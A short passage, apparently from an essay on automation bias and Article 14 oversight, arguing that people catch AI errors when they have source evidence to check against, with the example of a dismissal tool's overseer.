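People can sometimes improve on AI, however. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who could compare an answer with passages from the source caught most of the errors. The InkSync audit also worked well. In both cases, people had something outside the answer to compare it with, while the radiologists had to choose between their own reading of an image and the machine's. Awareness of automation bias, which Article 14 calls for, is unlikely to be enough without such evidence. A firm that puts the office manager in charge of overseeing a dismissal tool would need to give her the statute, the employee's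 file, enough time to compare them with the tool's output, and the authority to overrule it.
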